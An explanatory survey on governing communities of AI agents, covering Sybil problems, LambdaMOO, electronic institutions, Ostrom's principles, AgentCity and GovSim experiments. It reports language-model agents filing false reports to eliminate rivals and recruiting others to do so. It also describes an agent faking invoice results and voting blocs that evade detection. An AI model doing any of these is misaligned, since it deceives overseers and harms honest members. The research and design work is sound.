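# Governance of communities of AI agents: identity, self-regulation and dealings with human communities

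## What a community of AI agents is and what governing one involves

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with little step-by-step instruction. Most of today's agents run on a large language model, a system trained on a vast body of text to produce text. Surrounding software turns that text into actions such as sending a message, editing a file or buying a ticket. The person or organisation that runs an agent, and can change or stop it, is its operator. An agent community is a group of agents that interact repeatedly in a shared space, so that earlier dealings affect later ones. Governing a community means deciding who belongs to it, what members may do, what happens to a member who breaks a rule, and who may change the rules.

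A language model on its own carries nothing over from one session to the next. An agent with persistent memory writes notes to a file or database during a session, such as its name, a promise it made or another agent's broken promise. At the start of the next session, the software adds some of those notes to the text the model reads. This lets the agent keep a name, a working relationship or a debt for months. But anyone who can edit the notes can change what the agent will treat as its own history, and anyone who copies them can create a second agent with the same past.

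Most systems that contain several agents are not communities. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes multi-agent systems as things that people build for a particular task, such as booking holidays or managing power sources. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system for writing software, in which one agent plans, another executes the plan and a third reviews the result. These agents have nothing to disagree about except how best to write the code. If they work badly together, the developer manages the problem by redesigning them, so no politics is needed.

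### Four properties of an agent society

Lee and colleagues set a demanding standard for what they call a valid AI agent society. It must have four properties, and for each one they describe a system that lacks it.

They start with individualised objectives. Each agent must pursue its own interests, or those of its user, independently of any goal of the system as a whole. Agents can have the same objective, as in a market where each tries to maximise its own profit, but each must be able to keep pursuing its objective even when this conflicts with other agents or the system. The software-writing team doesn't meet this condition because its roles exist only to serve the common job.

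The next property is rules and governance. The agents must operate under constraints that determine which actions they may take, what information they can see, how disputes are resolved and what happens after a violation. Agents scattered across the open internet, each posting and negotiating for its own user through whatever channel is available, lack this property however often they interact. The constraints come from the system or platform that hosts the agents, and members need not have any say in them, so a platform whose owner dictates every rule would qualify. The property does not require self-governance, in which members make, apply and change their own rules.

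Autonomy requires that the agents make most of the decisions themselves, though a user may still give an agent a high-level goal. Darius and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that no software agent yet set its own goals without an overall goal from its developers, but that does not rule out a society under Lee and colleagues' definition. Lee and colleagues give algorithmic trading as an example that fails the autonomy requirement. Trading programs interact in great numbers, under strict regulation, each for the profit of its own firm, but they execute strategies that people wrote in advance, so Lee and colleagues would call this a society of firms.

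Finally, scale and complexity means a large population whose sustained dealings produce patterns that no one could infer from the individual members. Two or three agents negotiating prices are too few. Commercial chatbots also fall short, even though they serve billions of users, because they form no lasting relationships and have no influence on one another over time.

Lee and colleagues claim that no existing system has all four properties. AgentSociety, a simulation with 10,000 agents, reproduced political-style polarisation, but its agents had cooperative objectives and its designers had fixed the rules. In simulated markets, agents with competing profit motives have colluded, but these markets often had only two agents. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has many more, but its public posts do not show how far the agents, rather than the people prompting them, decided what to write.

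The verdict on Moltbook, then, largely reflects missing evidence. Objectives and autonomy depend on instructions that outsiders rarely see, so a system might have both without anyone being able to show it. Lee and colleagues also don't say how many agents make a large population. Governance problems can arise before a system has all four properties. A dozen agents that share a budget, for example, can overspend it and need some way to decide who pays. "Community" is the more useful word for such groups, since it covers any group whose members have repeated dealings with consequences.

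### Three senses of identity

To apply rules to its members, a community must be able to tell them apart and recognize them later. "Identity" here covers three things.

Continuity concerns whether today's agent is the same member that made a promise last week. Persistent memory provides much of this continuity. But an operator can replace the underlying model and keep the notes, or keep the model and wipe the notes, and it is far from obvious which resulting agent is still the old member. A recognisable account is simpler, consisting of a name and a login that others can address, trust or block. Answerability is a link from the account to a person or organisation that can explain what the agent did, pay for the damage or switch it off.

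Any of these can exist without the others. An agent with a long memory can open a new account and leave a bad reputation behind. Several operators can share one account. An account can have a spotless record going back years but no traceable person behind it.

Voting shows why the differences matter. Suppose ten agents, each with its own operator, vote on whether to limit how many messages a member may post in a day. Six want the limit and four oppose it, so it passes. If one of the four losing operators had registered three extra accounts before the vote, the limit would have failed seven to six, even though all ten operators held the same opinions as before. This is the Sybil problem, in which one party gains many votes or voices by controlling many accounts.

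Human forums have always had this problem, but a person who runs thirty false accounts has to write for all thirty, while an operator of agents can simply copy a file. Continuity does not prevent this, because each copy can build up its own memory, manner and record of reasonable behaviour. Only answerability really helps, since a community that knows the operator behind each account can count operators instead of accounts. However, somebody must then keep a register of operators, who lose their anonymity. If only operators count, the agents may not be members at all, and the community may have become something like Lee and colleagues' society of trading firms.

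### Norms, gates and inspectors

A convention is a common way of doing something that members follow because others do. If the agents on a forum begin each post with a one-line summary, an agent that leaves it out loses a few readers at most. A norm is a shared expectation about how members should behave, and breaking it draws disapproval or a penalty. A convention can become a norm without anyone deciding that it should, as when agents start rebuking those that omit the summary. An institution is a lasting set of roles, rules and procedures, including procedures for changing the rules. An elected moderator, a written list of offences and a vote that can amend the list would together make one. Economists, including Elinor Ostrom, known for her principles for managing shared resources, have long studied which of these arrangements sustain cooperation.

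There are two ways to make a rule hold, regimentation and enforcement. Regimentation means building a system so that nobody can carry out a forbidden action. Enforcement leaves the action possible, then detects and penalises it. For example, if passengers must pay before they board a train, a railway can regiment the rule by putting up gates that open only for a valid ticket. It can instead enforce the rule by leaving the platform open and sending inspectors through the carriages to fine anyone without a ticket.

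Regimentation is easy and tempting on a computer platform. The platform owner, meaning whoever controls the servers and code on which a community runs, can write a few lines of code that make it impossible for members to post more than ten times a day. But code can enforce only what its author managed to specify. Nobody knows how to write code that blocks every insult and allows every joke, so for such rules a community needs someone to judge violations and must decide who that will be.

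### LambdaMOO and the power of the platform owner

People met these problems online long before agents did. LambdaMOO was a MUD, or Multi-User Dungeon, which *Mudding* defines as a virtual reality that many participants can enter over a network and extend, and whose interface is entirely text. Its members were people who typed what their characters said and did, and could program new objects for others to use. Pavel Curtis, a researcher at Xerox PARC in California, started running it on his personal workstation in October 1990, according to his account in *Mudding*. Within a year, it had thousands of registered players, often with more than a hundred online at peak hours, according to 50 Years of Text Games' *LambdaMOO*.

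Administrators known as wizards had complete control over who could enter LambdaMOO and what they could do there. Stanford University's *The History of LambdaMoo* describes the wizards' growing workload and users' growing dislike of a small group with absolute power. The wizards tried a board of experienced players, then registration by e-mail to make newcomers more accountable, then lists and suspensions, but still could not keep up. On 9 December 1992, according to Stivale's *help manners* (1997), Curtis announced that the wizards would stop intervening in quarrels between players and act only as technicians. He acknowledged that he could still shut the place down, but told members they had "nothing to fear on that score for the foreseeable future".

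The wizards had stopped judging disputes before anyone else had a procedure for doing so. In March 1993 a player called Mr. Bungle used a programmed tool to force sexually explicit and violent text on female-presenting characters. Julian Dibbell's article *A Rape in Cyberspace* (1993) made the case famous, and noted that no real-world court had yet defined such an act as rape, so there was little hope of a ruling from outside. Members met and voiced their outrage, but they had no procedure for reaching a verdict and no sanctions to impose. One wizard, acting alone and rather reluctantly, eventually expelled the character permanently.

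Curtis then set up a system of petitions and ballots, and the first ballot created a dispute process with registered mediators. Stivale reports that a few members objected that he had founded the democracy by decree. They had a point, but probably no one else could have founded it, because only the wizards could make the software carry out the result of a vote.

Over the next three years, the members' institutions repeatedly faced cases in which the three senses of identity did not match. Mr. Bungle's owner was said to have come back under a new name, Dr_Jest, and the dispute process expelled that character too. Another character, Tchinek, claimed to be an account shared by a whole collective. Tchinek opened a dispute against every arbitrator at once and then withdrew it. Because the software barred arbitrators from judging anyone with whom they had already been in a dispute, nobody was left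 to judge Tchinek, and the wizards had to patch the code. A ballot in April 1995 then forbade members to use multiple characters to get around the rules, and extended a punishment to every character that the same typist controlled. This solves part of the Sybil problem, but only where someone can establish who the typist is.

Players could also use answerability against each other. In 1994 a player in a dispute with a character called SamIAm wrote to the administrator of the computer system that SamIAm's owner used at work. Before any mediator had ruled, the owner had to give up LambdaMOO altogether to protect a project that needed internet access. Stivale calls the handling of the case a gross subversion of the process, though he acknowledges being on friendly terms with the owner. A LambdaMOO wizard later denied that there had been any secret procedure. Whichever account is right, without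 any hearing, a complaint to the owner's workplace had more effect than the community's own penalty of a six-month suspension.

On 16 May 1996 the wizards took back the power to decide social questions, announcing that they were "reintroducing wizardly fiat". They kept petitions and ballots as a way for players to be heard. According to Stanford University's account, they said that the line between technical and social matters was less clear than they had once believed. Their point is fair, since closing Tchinek's loophole repaired some code but also determined who could be put on trial.

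The members' rules had some force. When votes failed, the wizards let them fail. Two arbitrators refused to punish Tchinek, although many members wanted it, and said that the system should be fixed instead. But the rules held only as long as the wizards went along with them. No ballot could have compelled the wizards to continue, because the rules were stored in a database on a machine that somebody else controlled. Stivale draws the same conclusion from the administrators' power to "pull the plug".

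AI agents are still more dependent. Curtis could delete a character, but the person playing it kept their memories and opinions and could complain elsewhere. An agent's operator can rewrite its instructions and edit its memory. Even if the platform owner never interferes, a vote among agents might therefore be decided by one operator who told most of them how to vote.

So it takes more than a written constitution or a tally of votes to know how a community of agents is governed. Three questions get at the rest:

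1. How does the community identify a member, and who answers for what that member does?
2. Who makes the rules and who enforces them, and can the platform owner or an operator override both?
3. On what terms does the group deal with people, including those who never agreed to deal with it?

Evidence about whether agents govern themselves can come from what they did, what their operators told them to do, or how observers interpreted the result. These are easy to confuse. A logged vote proves that the agents voted, but whether they were governing themselves depends on their instructions.

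## Institutions written as software, from auction houses to AgentCity

Computer scientists who worked on software agents in the 1990s wrote the institution before letting agents in, whereas LambdaMOO's members had to invent courts after they had joined. The agents were fairly simple programs that belonged to many different owners, some of them competitors, and whoever ran the institution could not inspect their code. So the designers gave up on making the agents trustworthy and worked on the rules for their interactions.

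*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) describes an electronic institution as a machine-readable specification of roles and norms, together with software that admits agents and applies sanctions. Ghoroghi credits the idea to a 2001 paper by Marc Esteva and colleagues. The specification divides activity into scenes, which *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems* (Johnson, 2026) describes as structured encounters in which agents may make only certain kinds of statement.

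### A buyer at the fish auction

The standard example comes from Pablo Noriega, who modelled the fish market at Blanes, a port in Catalonia. An auctioneer calls out a high price and keeps lowering it until a buyer stops the count. The electronic version has roles such as buyer, seller, auctioneer and accountant, each with a list of messages. An auctioneer can announce a price or declare a lot sold, but a "sold" message from a buyer has no effect.

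Suppose a restaurant owner sends an agent to buy a crate of hake for at most €50. The agent first enters an admission scene, where it can only apply and show its credit. A clerk program registers it with €100 of credit. Only then can the agent move to the auction scene, because the specification contains no path there that skips admission. The auctioneer opens at €60 and counts down, and the agent bids at €45. If another buyer had bid at the same moment, the auctioneer would have restarted the count at a higher price. Nobody did, so the software records the sale and obliges the agent to pay €45. The agent can stay to bid on other lots, but every path to the exit runs through a settlement scene, where it must pay before it can leave.

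Most of this is regimentation. The agent can't bid before it registers or declare itself the winner, however its owner has programmed it. A bid of €120 is less clear-cut, because it is a permitted message at a permitted time from an agent that can't afford it. The designer can block such bids, or let the auctioneer accept one, discover the shortfall and fine the buyer. An agent can always drop its connection without paying. The market can then do little more than keep any deposit and refuse to readmit the agent. As Ghoroghi points out, sanctions in an electronic institution work only to the extent that agents value something the institution controls.

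The buyers have no say in any of this and would have to ask the programmer if they wanted bids to go up instead of down.

### Ostrom's principles as executable rules

Researchers who wanted software agents to run an institution for themselves borrowed from Elinor Ostrom. She studied fisheries, irrigation systems, forests and pastures that their users had managed, in some cases for centuries, without dividing them into private plots or handing them to the state. Each is a commons, a resource that all members draw on and that overuse can destroy. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she listed eight principles that the lasting ones shared:

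1. It is clear who may use the resource and where the resource ends.
2. The rules on how much members take and contribute suit local conditions.
3. Most of those who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors watch the resource and its users, and either answer to the users or are users themselves.
5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.
6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
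7. Outside authorities respect the members' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource belongs to a larger system, smaller institutions nest inside larger ones.

*Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, 2012) turned these observations about people into a specification for programs. It deals with systems that have no central controller, where agents compete for resources and make both deliberate and accidental errors. The paper argues that in such systems a lasting method of distributing resources matters more than an optimal distribution. It states its rules in the event calculus, a logic for working out what is true at a given moment from the events that have happened. Each rule pairs conditions with a consequence, so a computer can run the rulebook directly.

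An invented example shows how rules of this kind work. Four agents, Ash, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, draw water for four farms from a tank that holds 60 units. An agent has the power to make a claim if it is a member, is not under suspension and has not already claimed in this round. Ash and Birch claim 30 units each, and Cedar and Dogwood claim 15 each, which makes 90. The members have previously voted to ration water when claims exceed supply, so the agent in the role of allocator gives everyone two-thirds of their claim: 20, 20, 10 and 10. (Had they voted for a queue, with Ash and Birch at the front, Cedar and Dogwood would have got nothing.)

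Birch then draws 25 units instead of 20. A monitor reports it, and the rulebook derives from the report that Birch has one offence, for which the penalty is a warning. After a second offence Birch would lose the power to claim in the next round, and after a third it would lose its membership. Birch appeals on the grounds that its valve had stuck, and the arbitrator accepts the explanation. Birch's count goes back to zero, so its next offence will again bring only a warning. Accidental errors are one reason to want both appeals and a scale of penalties, since expelling agents at the first offence would gradually remove members whose equipment had failed.

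Johnson credits Pitt and colleagues with establishing that self-organising institutions can sustainably govern shared resources. A more cautious reading is that such rules can sustain a simulated commons, since the people who run a simulation also write its agents and so decide how they cheat. The logic also depends on the events reported to it. If the monitor lies about Birch, the rulebook will produce the wrong penalty even when its rules are applied correctly.

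### AgentCity's separation of powers

Agents built on language models can read a rulebook in plain English, so in principle they need none of this machinery, but two designs from 2026 keep much of it. Both come from Anbang Ruan of the NetX Foundation. NetX's *The Social Layer* presents the foundation's own project as a digital nation-state for agents.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) objects that existing frameworks let an agent plan, carry out and evaluate its own work. It proposes separating these powers rather than relying on better-behaved models. In AgentCity, agents legislate, software executes and humans judge. The laws are smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers hold and none can alter unnoticed.

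AgentCity has three levels of contract. Humans write the foundational contracts, which fix who may take part and what the economy is for, and the procedural contracts, which fix how laws pass. Agents can change neither. They legislate only at the lowest level, where a law divides a job into tasks and sets each task's budget, deadline and quality standard. Its designers claim self-governance only for "task legislation, not institutional reform". LambdaMOO's voters had much more power than this, at least formally.

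In AgentCity, a proposal needs five sponsors. The agents see performance data, take a straw poll and hold up to three rounds of discussion, speaking in random order. At least 60 percent of them must then vote, and each voter ranks all the options from best to worst. The votes are counted by Copeland's method, which compares the options two at a time and picks the one that wins the most comparisons.

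The result can differ from an ordinary count of first choices. Suppose nine agents are choosing between plans A, B and C. Four rank them A, B, C, three rank them C, B, A, and two rank them B, C, A. A wins on first choices, with four votes. But five of the nine prefer B to A, and six prefer B to C, so B beats each rival head to head and wins under Copeland, despite having the fewest first choices. If options tie, AgentCity uses the Minimax rule, which favours the option whose worst head-to-head defeat was smallest. The designers chose this system partly because it is harder to manipulate than a count of first choices, though they acknowledge that no reasonable voting rule can fully prevent tactical voting.

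Full rankings also help expose voting blocs. The software measures how closely each pair of agents' rankings agree and flags pairs that agree suspiciously often. This check is necessary because AgentCity gives one vote to each agent rather than to each owner, so an owner can gain votes by registering more agents (the Sybil problem). Each agent must put down a deposit when it registers, but a rich owner can still buy extra votes. The check may never detect a bloc that is small or that coordinates only on the votes that matter.

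After the vote, software checks the winning plan against the constitution. A plan that exceeds the budget, for instance, cannot become law. A clerk agent then fills in a contract template, and another check compares the contract with the approved plan item by item.

Suppose an agent wins a contract to check 500 invoices, but checks only 100 and makes up the other results. Before anyone evaluates the work, the agent must submit a cryptographic fingerprint of its activity log, so it can't rewrite the log later. A monitoring module compares the agent's behaviour with its past behaviour and freezes the task if the two differ sharply. If the work is valuable, other agents repeat it and compare results, and disputed cases go to a person. A panel of at least five people can then cut the owner's deposit, lower the agent's reputation or freeze the agent. The panel punishes the owner because the owner,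 unlike the agent, has money and legal standing.

AgentCity expects this to deter cheating when

chance of detection × deposit × share of the deposit forfeited > profit from cheating.

With a deposit of $100, a forfeit of half and a possible profit of $20, detection has to succeed more than 40 percent of the time for cheating to lose money on average. Nobody has yet measured how often it would succeed. It would fail more often if the agents that repeat a task all run on the same model as the cheating agent, since they'd tend to make the same mistakes. An owner who doesn't mind losing the deposit can also let the agent keep cheating until somebody catches it.

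No completed test shows whether any of this works. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, September 2026) notes that AgentCity reports no completed evaluation. AgentCity's designers describe their main experiments as in progress and have run only pilots, with five agents and mock contracts. The full experiment will run 200 agents, 15 percent of them adversarial, for 200 rounds and compare four versions, each adding more of Ostrom's principles. Halfway through, the experimenters will remove 20 of the most reputable agents and add 15 hostile ones. Five of the hostile agents will vote as a bloc by submitting identical rankings, which is the easiest kind of bloc to detect. A fixed decision procedure will stand in for the human panel. Even complete success would not show that real people would judge well, or that real owners would rein in their agents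 after a fine.

The human panel can freeze AgentCity's agents and amend the constitution above them, so it is also odd for the designers to claim that AgentCity satisfies Ostrom's seventh principle. Their reason is that no outsider can override a contract once agents have deployed it. There are good safety reasons for the panel's power, but it means that the agents govern themselves only as long as the panel lets them, as LambdaMOO's players did under the wizards.

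### A checklist of sixteen institutions

Ruan's *Governance by Design* (2026) takes a broader view, based on the work of the American sociologist Talcott Parsons. Parsons held that every lasting society must do four things: obtain resources, set and pursue collective goals, hold its members together, and pass on its values. Each of these tasks in turn requires the same four, which gives a grid of sixteen cells. Ruan assigns an institution to every cell, from a body that raises capital to one that guards the society's ultimate values.

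Several of these would deal with the agent that made up its invoice results. One sets the standards for verifying the identities of the agent and its owner. An enforcement body detects the violation and applies penalties that escalate from a warning to throttling, suspension, removal and finally the loss of a deposit. A court hears appeals and builds up precedents. This arrangement is close to Ostrom's fourth, fifth and sixth principles, but it uses more offices.

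Ruan applied the grid to OpenClaw, an open-source framework that people use to run their own agents, and to the services around it, including Moltbook. The grid has 64 yes-or-no items, four per cell, and the ecosystem had at most 19 percent of them. The enforcement cell scored two out of four. No institution in the ecosystem coordinated with any other.

A low score means that OpenClaw lacks things on Ruan's list, but nobody has built an agent society with everything on the list to find out whether it would behave better. Ruan describes the mapping as an interpretive heuristic rather than a falsifiable claim. NetX also says that it applied Parsons' framework to its own architecture only after the fact, as "a completeness check". That is a sensible use for such a list, which can remind a designer who has written a penal code to add an appeals process but offers little help in choosing between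 two penal codes.

### What happens when agents can report one another

Ye and Steinhardt found in July 2026 that this choice can matter a great deal. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* tested language-model agents under five versions of a single institution, a procedure for reporting rule-breakers.

The agents competed in three simulated settings. In the first, they marketed products on social media, and 64 simulated users voted for their favourite posts. In the second, they ran rival chatbot services. In the third, they fished a shared lake that overfishing could ruin. Each setting had written norms based on real policies, such as a ban on deceptive product claims. Any agent could report another, and agents the system removed earned nothing afterwards. Each simulation ran for 15 rounds, and Ye and Steinhardt repeated each one eight times.

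Half of the agents in every run were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of them bad with prompts, which ranged from telling the agent to win at all costs to explicitly telling it to use the reporting system as a weapon. They made others bad by further training a model on harmful advice and insecure code, material unrelated to marketing or fishing. Earlier research had shown that such narrow training can make a model misbehave much more widely.

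In the simplest version, any report led to immediate removal. The agents trained on bad advice broke the norms more often, as expected, but in the marketing and chatbot settings they also filed many false reports against their competitors. The system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. Nobody had trained or told the bad agents to abuse the reporting system. Some of them discussed using reports to eliminate competitors in their written reasoning, which none of the good agents did. A few also tried to recruit other agents to file reports.

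On the lake, the same kind of agent mostly told the truth. Ye and Steinhardt's explanation is that a marketing agent gains when any rival is removed, honest or not, while a fishing agent gains most when those who overfish are removed. This fits the results well, though it is an inference from three settings. Agents with aggressive prompts were less discriminating and filed so many false reports on the lake that most of the population was gone within three rounds.

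In the next version, called Checked, a small language model examined each report and removed the accused only if it found a clear violation. But a liar whose report was rejected faced no penalty and could try again in the next round. Backfire, a harsher version, removed the reporter whenever the checker rejected a report. This deterred liars, but it also removed honest agents that had made a mistake.

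The last two versions keep a reputation for each reporter. In RepVote, an agent with *v* confirmed and *f* rejected reports has the reputation

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*).

A newcomer therefore starts with a reputation of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to the accused agent's suspicion score, and the system checks the accused when that score reaches 2/3, so one report from a newcomer is enough. After two rejected reports, an agent's reputation falls to 2/5, and it takes two reports at that reputation to trigger a check.

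RepVote's weakness is that an agent can offset false reports with true ones. An agent that files one true report for every two false ones will settle at a reputation of about 1/3 and can stay there forever. EscRepVote prevents this by making each false report count for more than the last. The first adds *k* to the denominator of the agent's reputation, the second adds 2*k*, and the third 3*k*. With *k* = 3, two false reports bring a newcomer down to 2/12, and it then takes four reports at that reputation to trigger a check. If an agent keeps lying at a steady rate, its reputation will keep falling however many true reports it mixes in. The system never removes an agent for lying in its reports, but gives those reports less and less weight, as a numerical version of Ostrom's graduated penalty.

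Ye and Steinhardt compared the versions by measuring how many bad agents each removed relative to the good agents it removed by mistake. A score of 1 means the system did no better than removing agents at random. They ran twelve tests, one for each combination of the three settings and four kinds of bad agent.

| Version | What happens after a report | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
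| Naive | The system removes the accused | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Checked | A model checks the accused first | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Backfire | As Checked, but a rejected report removes the reporter | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | Reports count according to the reporter's reputation | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | As RepVote, with growing penalties for false reports | 1.77 | 4.47 |

The naive system did worse than chance in five of the twelve tests. Backfire had some of the best results, especially against agents instructed to abuse the system, but also the worst result of all. EscRepVote came first or second in eleven tests, and in eight of them it needed less checking than Checked did. It looks like the safest choice for most operators, who won't know exactly what kind of cheats to expect. An operator who does know might do better with another system.

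There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Every agent was either good or bad, and half were bad. The model that decided who had really broken the norms agreed with a more expensive judge in only 81 to 89 percent of cases. Most importantly for a real community, the membership never changed. An agent with a ruined reputation could not open a new account and start again at 2/3, as it could on most of the internet. EscRepVote therefore needs a reliable way to recognise returning members, which schemes that give agents lasting identifiers try to provide.

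### Rules written for simpler programs

The fish-market buyer could do only what its programmer had foreseen, and its bids were either valid or invalid. A language-model agent can misread a rule or use it in a way nobody intended, so institutions designed for agents like the fish-market buyer may not be able to constrain it.

Ruan concedes in *Governance by Design* that deceptive agents will treat institutions as obstacles to get around, and answers that the sixteen cells of the grid specify what to build, which game theory and cryptography must then make robust. This is reasonable, but it leaves the hardest part, making the institutions robust, to others. All five of Ye and Steinhardt's systems could fill the same cell, the one for detecting and punishing violations, yet some of them did worse than chance.

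AgentCity guards against misreading by keeping language models away from the final text of the law. Agents vote on a plan in ordinary language, a clerk agent copies its terms into a template, and a simple program confirms that the two match. This should catch most copying errors, as long as the clerks are honest, which the designers assume for now. But if most voters misunderstood the plan, the software will enforce something they never meant to approve. This is a realistic worry, since Rehm found that agents' votes on a law to expel a member changed sharply depending on what the ballot showed of the law's effects. The template also works only for terms such as budgets and deadlines. A rule against deceptive advertising still needs a judge, and in Ye and Steinhardt's experiments the judge was another language model, which an agent could try to fool. Ye and Steinhardt say they did not test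 this.

For buildings, Ghoroghi proposes to bring back the gate in the form of an independent computer model of the building. The model would stand between the agents and the equipment and block any command that broke the rules. If an agent misread the rule on minimum temperatures, or tried to argue its way out of it, the radiators would still stay on. But the model can be wrong too, because sensors drift and buildings change. Ghoroghi therefore wants it to report its margin of error, and wants people to have some recourse when it blocks a command it should have allowed.

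## A shared fishery whose AI members write the laws

AgentCity would let agents write laws about tasks, but its designers haven't finished testing it. Other researchers have completed tests of a smaller society, in which five agents share a lake and can pass laws on how much fish each may catch and who must leave.

### GovSim and its ruined lakes

The lake comes from the Governance of the Commons Simulation, or GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents, all running on the same language model, play fishermen called John, Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately decides how much to catch, and then all five learn what the others took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons. The game ends after twelve months, or earlier if fewer than 5 tons are left.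 The group can safely take 50 tons a month, or 10 each, but any agent can take more, and the others can respond only by objecting in the discussion.

Most models of the time overfished the lake until the stock collapsed, many of them in the first month, before the agents had talked to each other. Piatti and colleagues also applied the same mathematics to a shared pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o, the best of the fifteen models, sustained the resource for the full year in 8 of its 15 runs. GPT-4-turbo succeeded in every run on the lake but failed in every run on the pasture.

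Overuse rose by 22 percent when Piatti and colleagues stopped the four most successful models from talking. Groups lasted four months longer on average when each agent's memory included one added sentence, warning that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. The idea comes from moral philosophy, where an action is tested by asking what would happen if everybody did it. But the sentence also contained the correct limit, so the agents may just have copied that number.

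How the scenario is described also affects the outcome. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, confirmed which models passed and failed on the lake, then tested a scenario in which housemates had to clear trash before it made their home unlivable. GPT-4o-mini, which had emptied the lake in the first month, kept the house livable for all twelve months. Some groups discussed taking turns, which none had done on the lake. This is presumably because the models' training data included many examples of chore rotas.

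Later experiments added some government to the fishery. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) let agents vote on a shared policy written in plain language and choose whom to punish. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) found that groups with elected leaders did better than groups with appointed leaders or none. *Restitution Over Deterrence* tested letting agents decide by majority vote to return an offender's catch to the lake. Groups with this vote did 2.7 to 4.3 times better against a greedy outsider, who otherwise emptied the lake within two or three rounds.

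In each case the experimenters had chosen the institution. In September 2026, Rehm, a researcher at Meta, published GovSim-SelfGovern, a version that leaves more of that choice to the agents.

### How many members the lake can feed

The stock of fish follows a short formula:

next stock = min(next capacity, 2 × (current stock − total catch))

If the total catch exceeds the stock, the bracket counts as zero. "Min" means the smaller of the two values, so the lake never holds more than its capacity.

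A full lake holds 100 fish. If the group catches 50, the remaining 50 double and the lake is full again. If it catches 60, the remaining 40 double to only 80. If the agents then go back to catching 50 each round, since 50 was safe before, the stock falls from 80 to 60, then to 20, and the next round there aren't 50 fish to catch.

An agent needs 7 units a round to live, so five agents need 35. An agent that catches less must draw on its savings, and if they don't cover the gap, it starves and leaves the game for good. On the lake of 100, the group can easily repair a mistake. If it cuts back to the 35 it needs after the catch of 60, the stock will recover from 80 to 90 and then to 100.

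Rehm ran three versions of the lake. In the abundant one, capacity stays at 100. In the version called Duress, it drops to 65, which yields 32.5 a round, slightly less than the 35 that five members need. The group can just get by if it saves some of the early surplus. In the Fatal version, capacity drops to 56, which yields 28 a round, enough for four members at 7 each. Unless the group has saved resources outside the lake, it must shrink or somebody will starve.

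### From proposal to law

After each catch, the agents talk, and each may then propose one law, written as a short Python program. A law can cap catches, fine agents that exceed the cap, move resources between members and a common treasury, or remove a member.

Software checks each proposal by running it on a copy of the game. It rejects any law that creates resources from nothing, sets a catch limit too low for an agent to live on, or removes everyone. The author gets two chances to repair a rejected law. A valid law goes to a vote. Voters see a one-sentence summary and a list of the changes the law would make immediately, but not its code. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically every round until the agents amend or repeal it.

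The trial run can miss faults. An agent running on Mistral Small 4 wrote a law that topped up poor members' accounts but did not take the money out of the treasury. No member qualified on the day of the test, so the faulty line did not run, and the law passed. Afterwards, whenever a member did qualify, the checker cancelled the payment.

The agents had more say here than they would in AgentCity, but they could not change the voting rule or the checker. They also did not come up with exile on their own, because the instructions for every proposal listed the properties of an agent that a law could change, including whether it was still in the game. The agents themselves decided when a member should go and how to choose which one.

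### What the laws achieved

Rehm tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba's Qwen team and Mistral, running each model five times in each condition, for a total of 40 runs per condition. A run succeeded if the group lasted all twelve rounds and nobody starved. Members removed by law did not count as starved, so a group could expel four of its five members and still succeed.

| Lake | Who could make laws | Successful runs out of 40 | Average members left at the end |
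|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | Nobody | 21 | 3.12 |
| Abundant | Majority | 30 | 3.98 |
| Duress | Nobody | 2 | 0.53 |
| Duress | Majority | 2 | 0.62 |
| Fatal | Nobody | 0 | 0.45 |
| Fatal | Majority | 1 | 0.45 |
| Fatal | Majority, with extended reasoning | 11 | 0.82 |
| Fatal | One dictator | 6 | 0.47 |
| Fatal | Majority, with 100 units in the treasury | 11 | 1.40 |

On the abundant lake, groups succeeded in 75.0 percent of runs with laws and 52.5 percent of runs without them. Rehm matched each run that had laws to a run of the same model without them. In 12 pairs only the group with laws succeeded, and in 3 pairs only the group without them did. If laws made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur 3.5 percent of the time (p = .035). But this was one of six comparisons, which makes it more likely that at least one would look significant by chance. Correcting for this raises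 p to .211, so the evidence that laws helped is weak.

The change also varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes in five runs to four, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one. Laws brought no significant improvement under scarcity.

Rehm then tried three changes on the Fatal lake. Extended reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem for longer before it answers, raised the number of successes from one to eleven. All eleven groups succeeded by reducing their membership. But groups running on Qwen 3.5 Flash lasted an average of only 2.8 rounds with extended reasoning, compared with 10.4 without it.

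A treasury of 100 units also produced eleven successes, but ten of those groups kept all five members because the treasury could cover the shortfall for the whole game. A full Fatal lake yields 28 units a round and five agents need 35, so the treasury has to supply 7. At that rate, 100 units last 14 rounds, two more than the game. The game did not distribute the treasury automatically, so the agents still had to pass a law to share it out. Five of the eight models had no successes even with the treasury.

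In the dictator version, one agent could enact any valid law without a vote, and the checker blocked any law that would remove the dictator. This version produced six successes, too few to rule out chance, and four of them came from one model, Qwen 3.5 122B. Dictators also enacted slightly fewer laws per run than majorities did, so it is hard to say whether one-agent rule is bad for the lake or these dictators were not very active.

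### Exile bills that almost never passed

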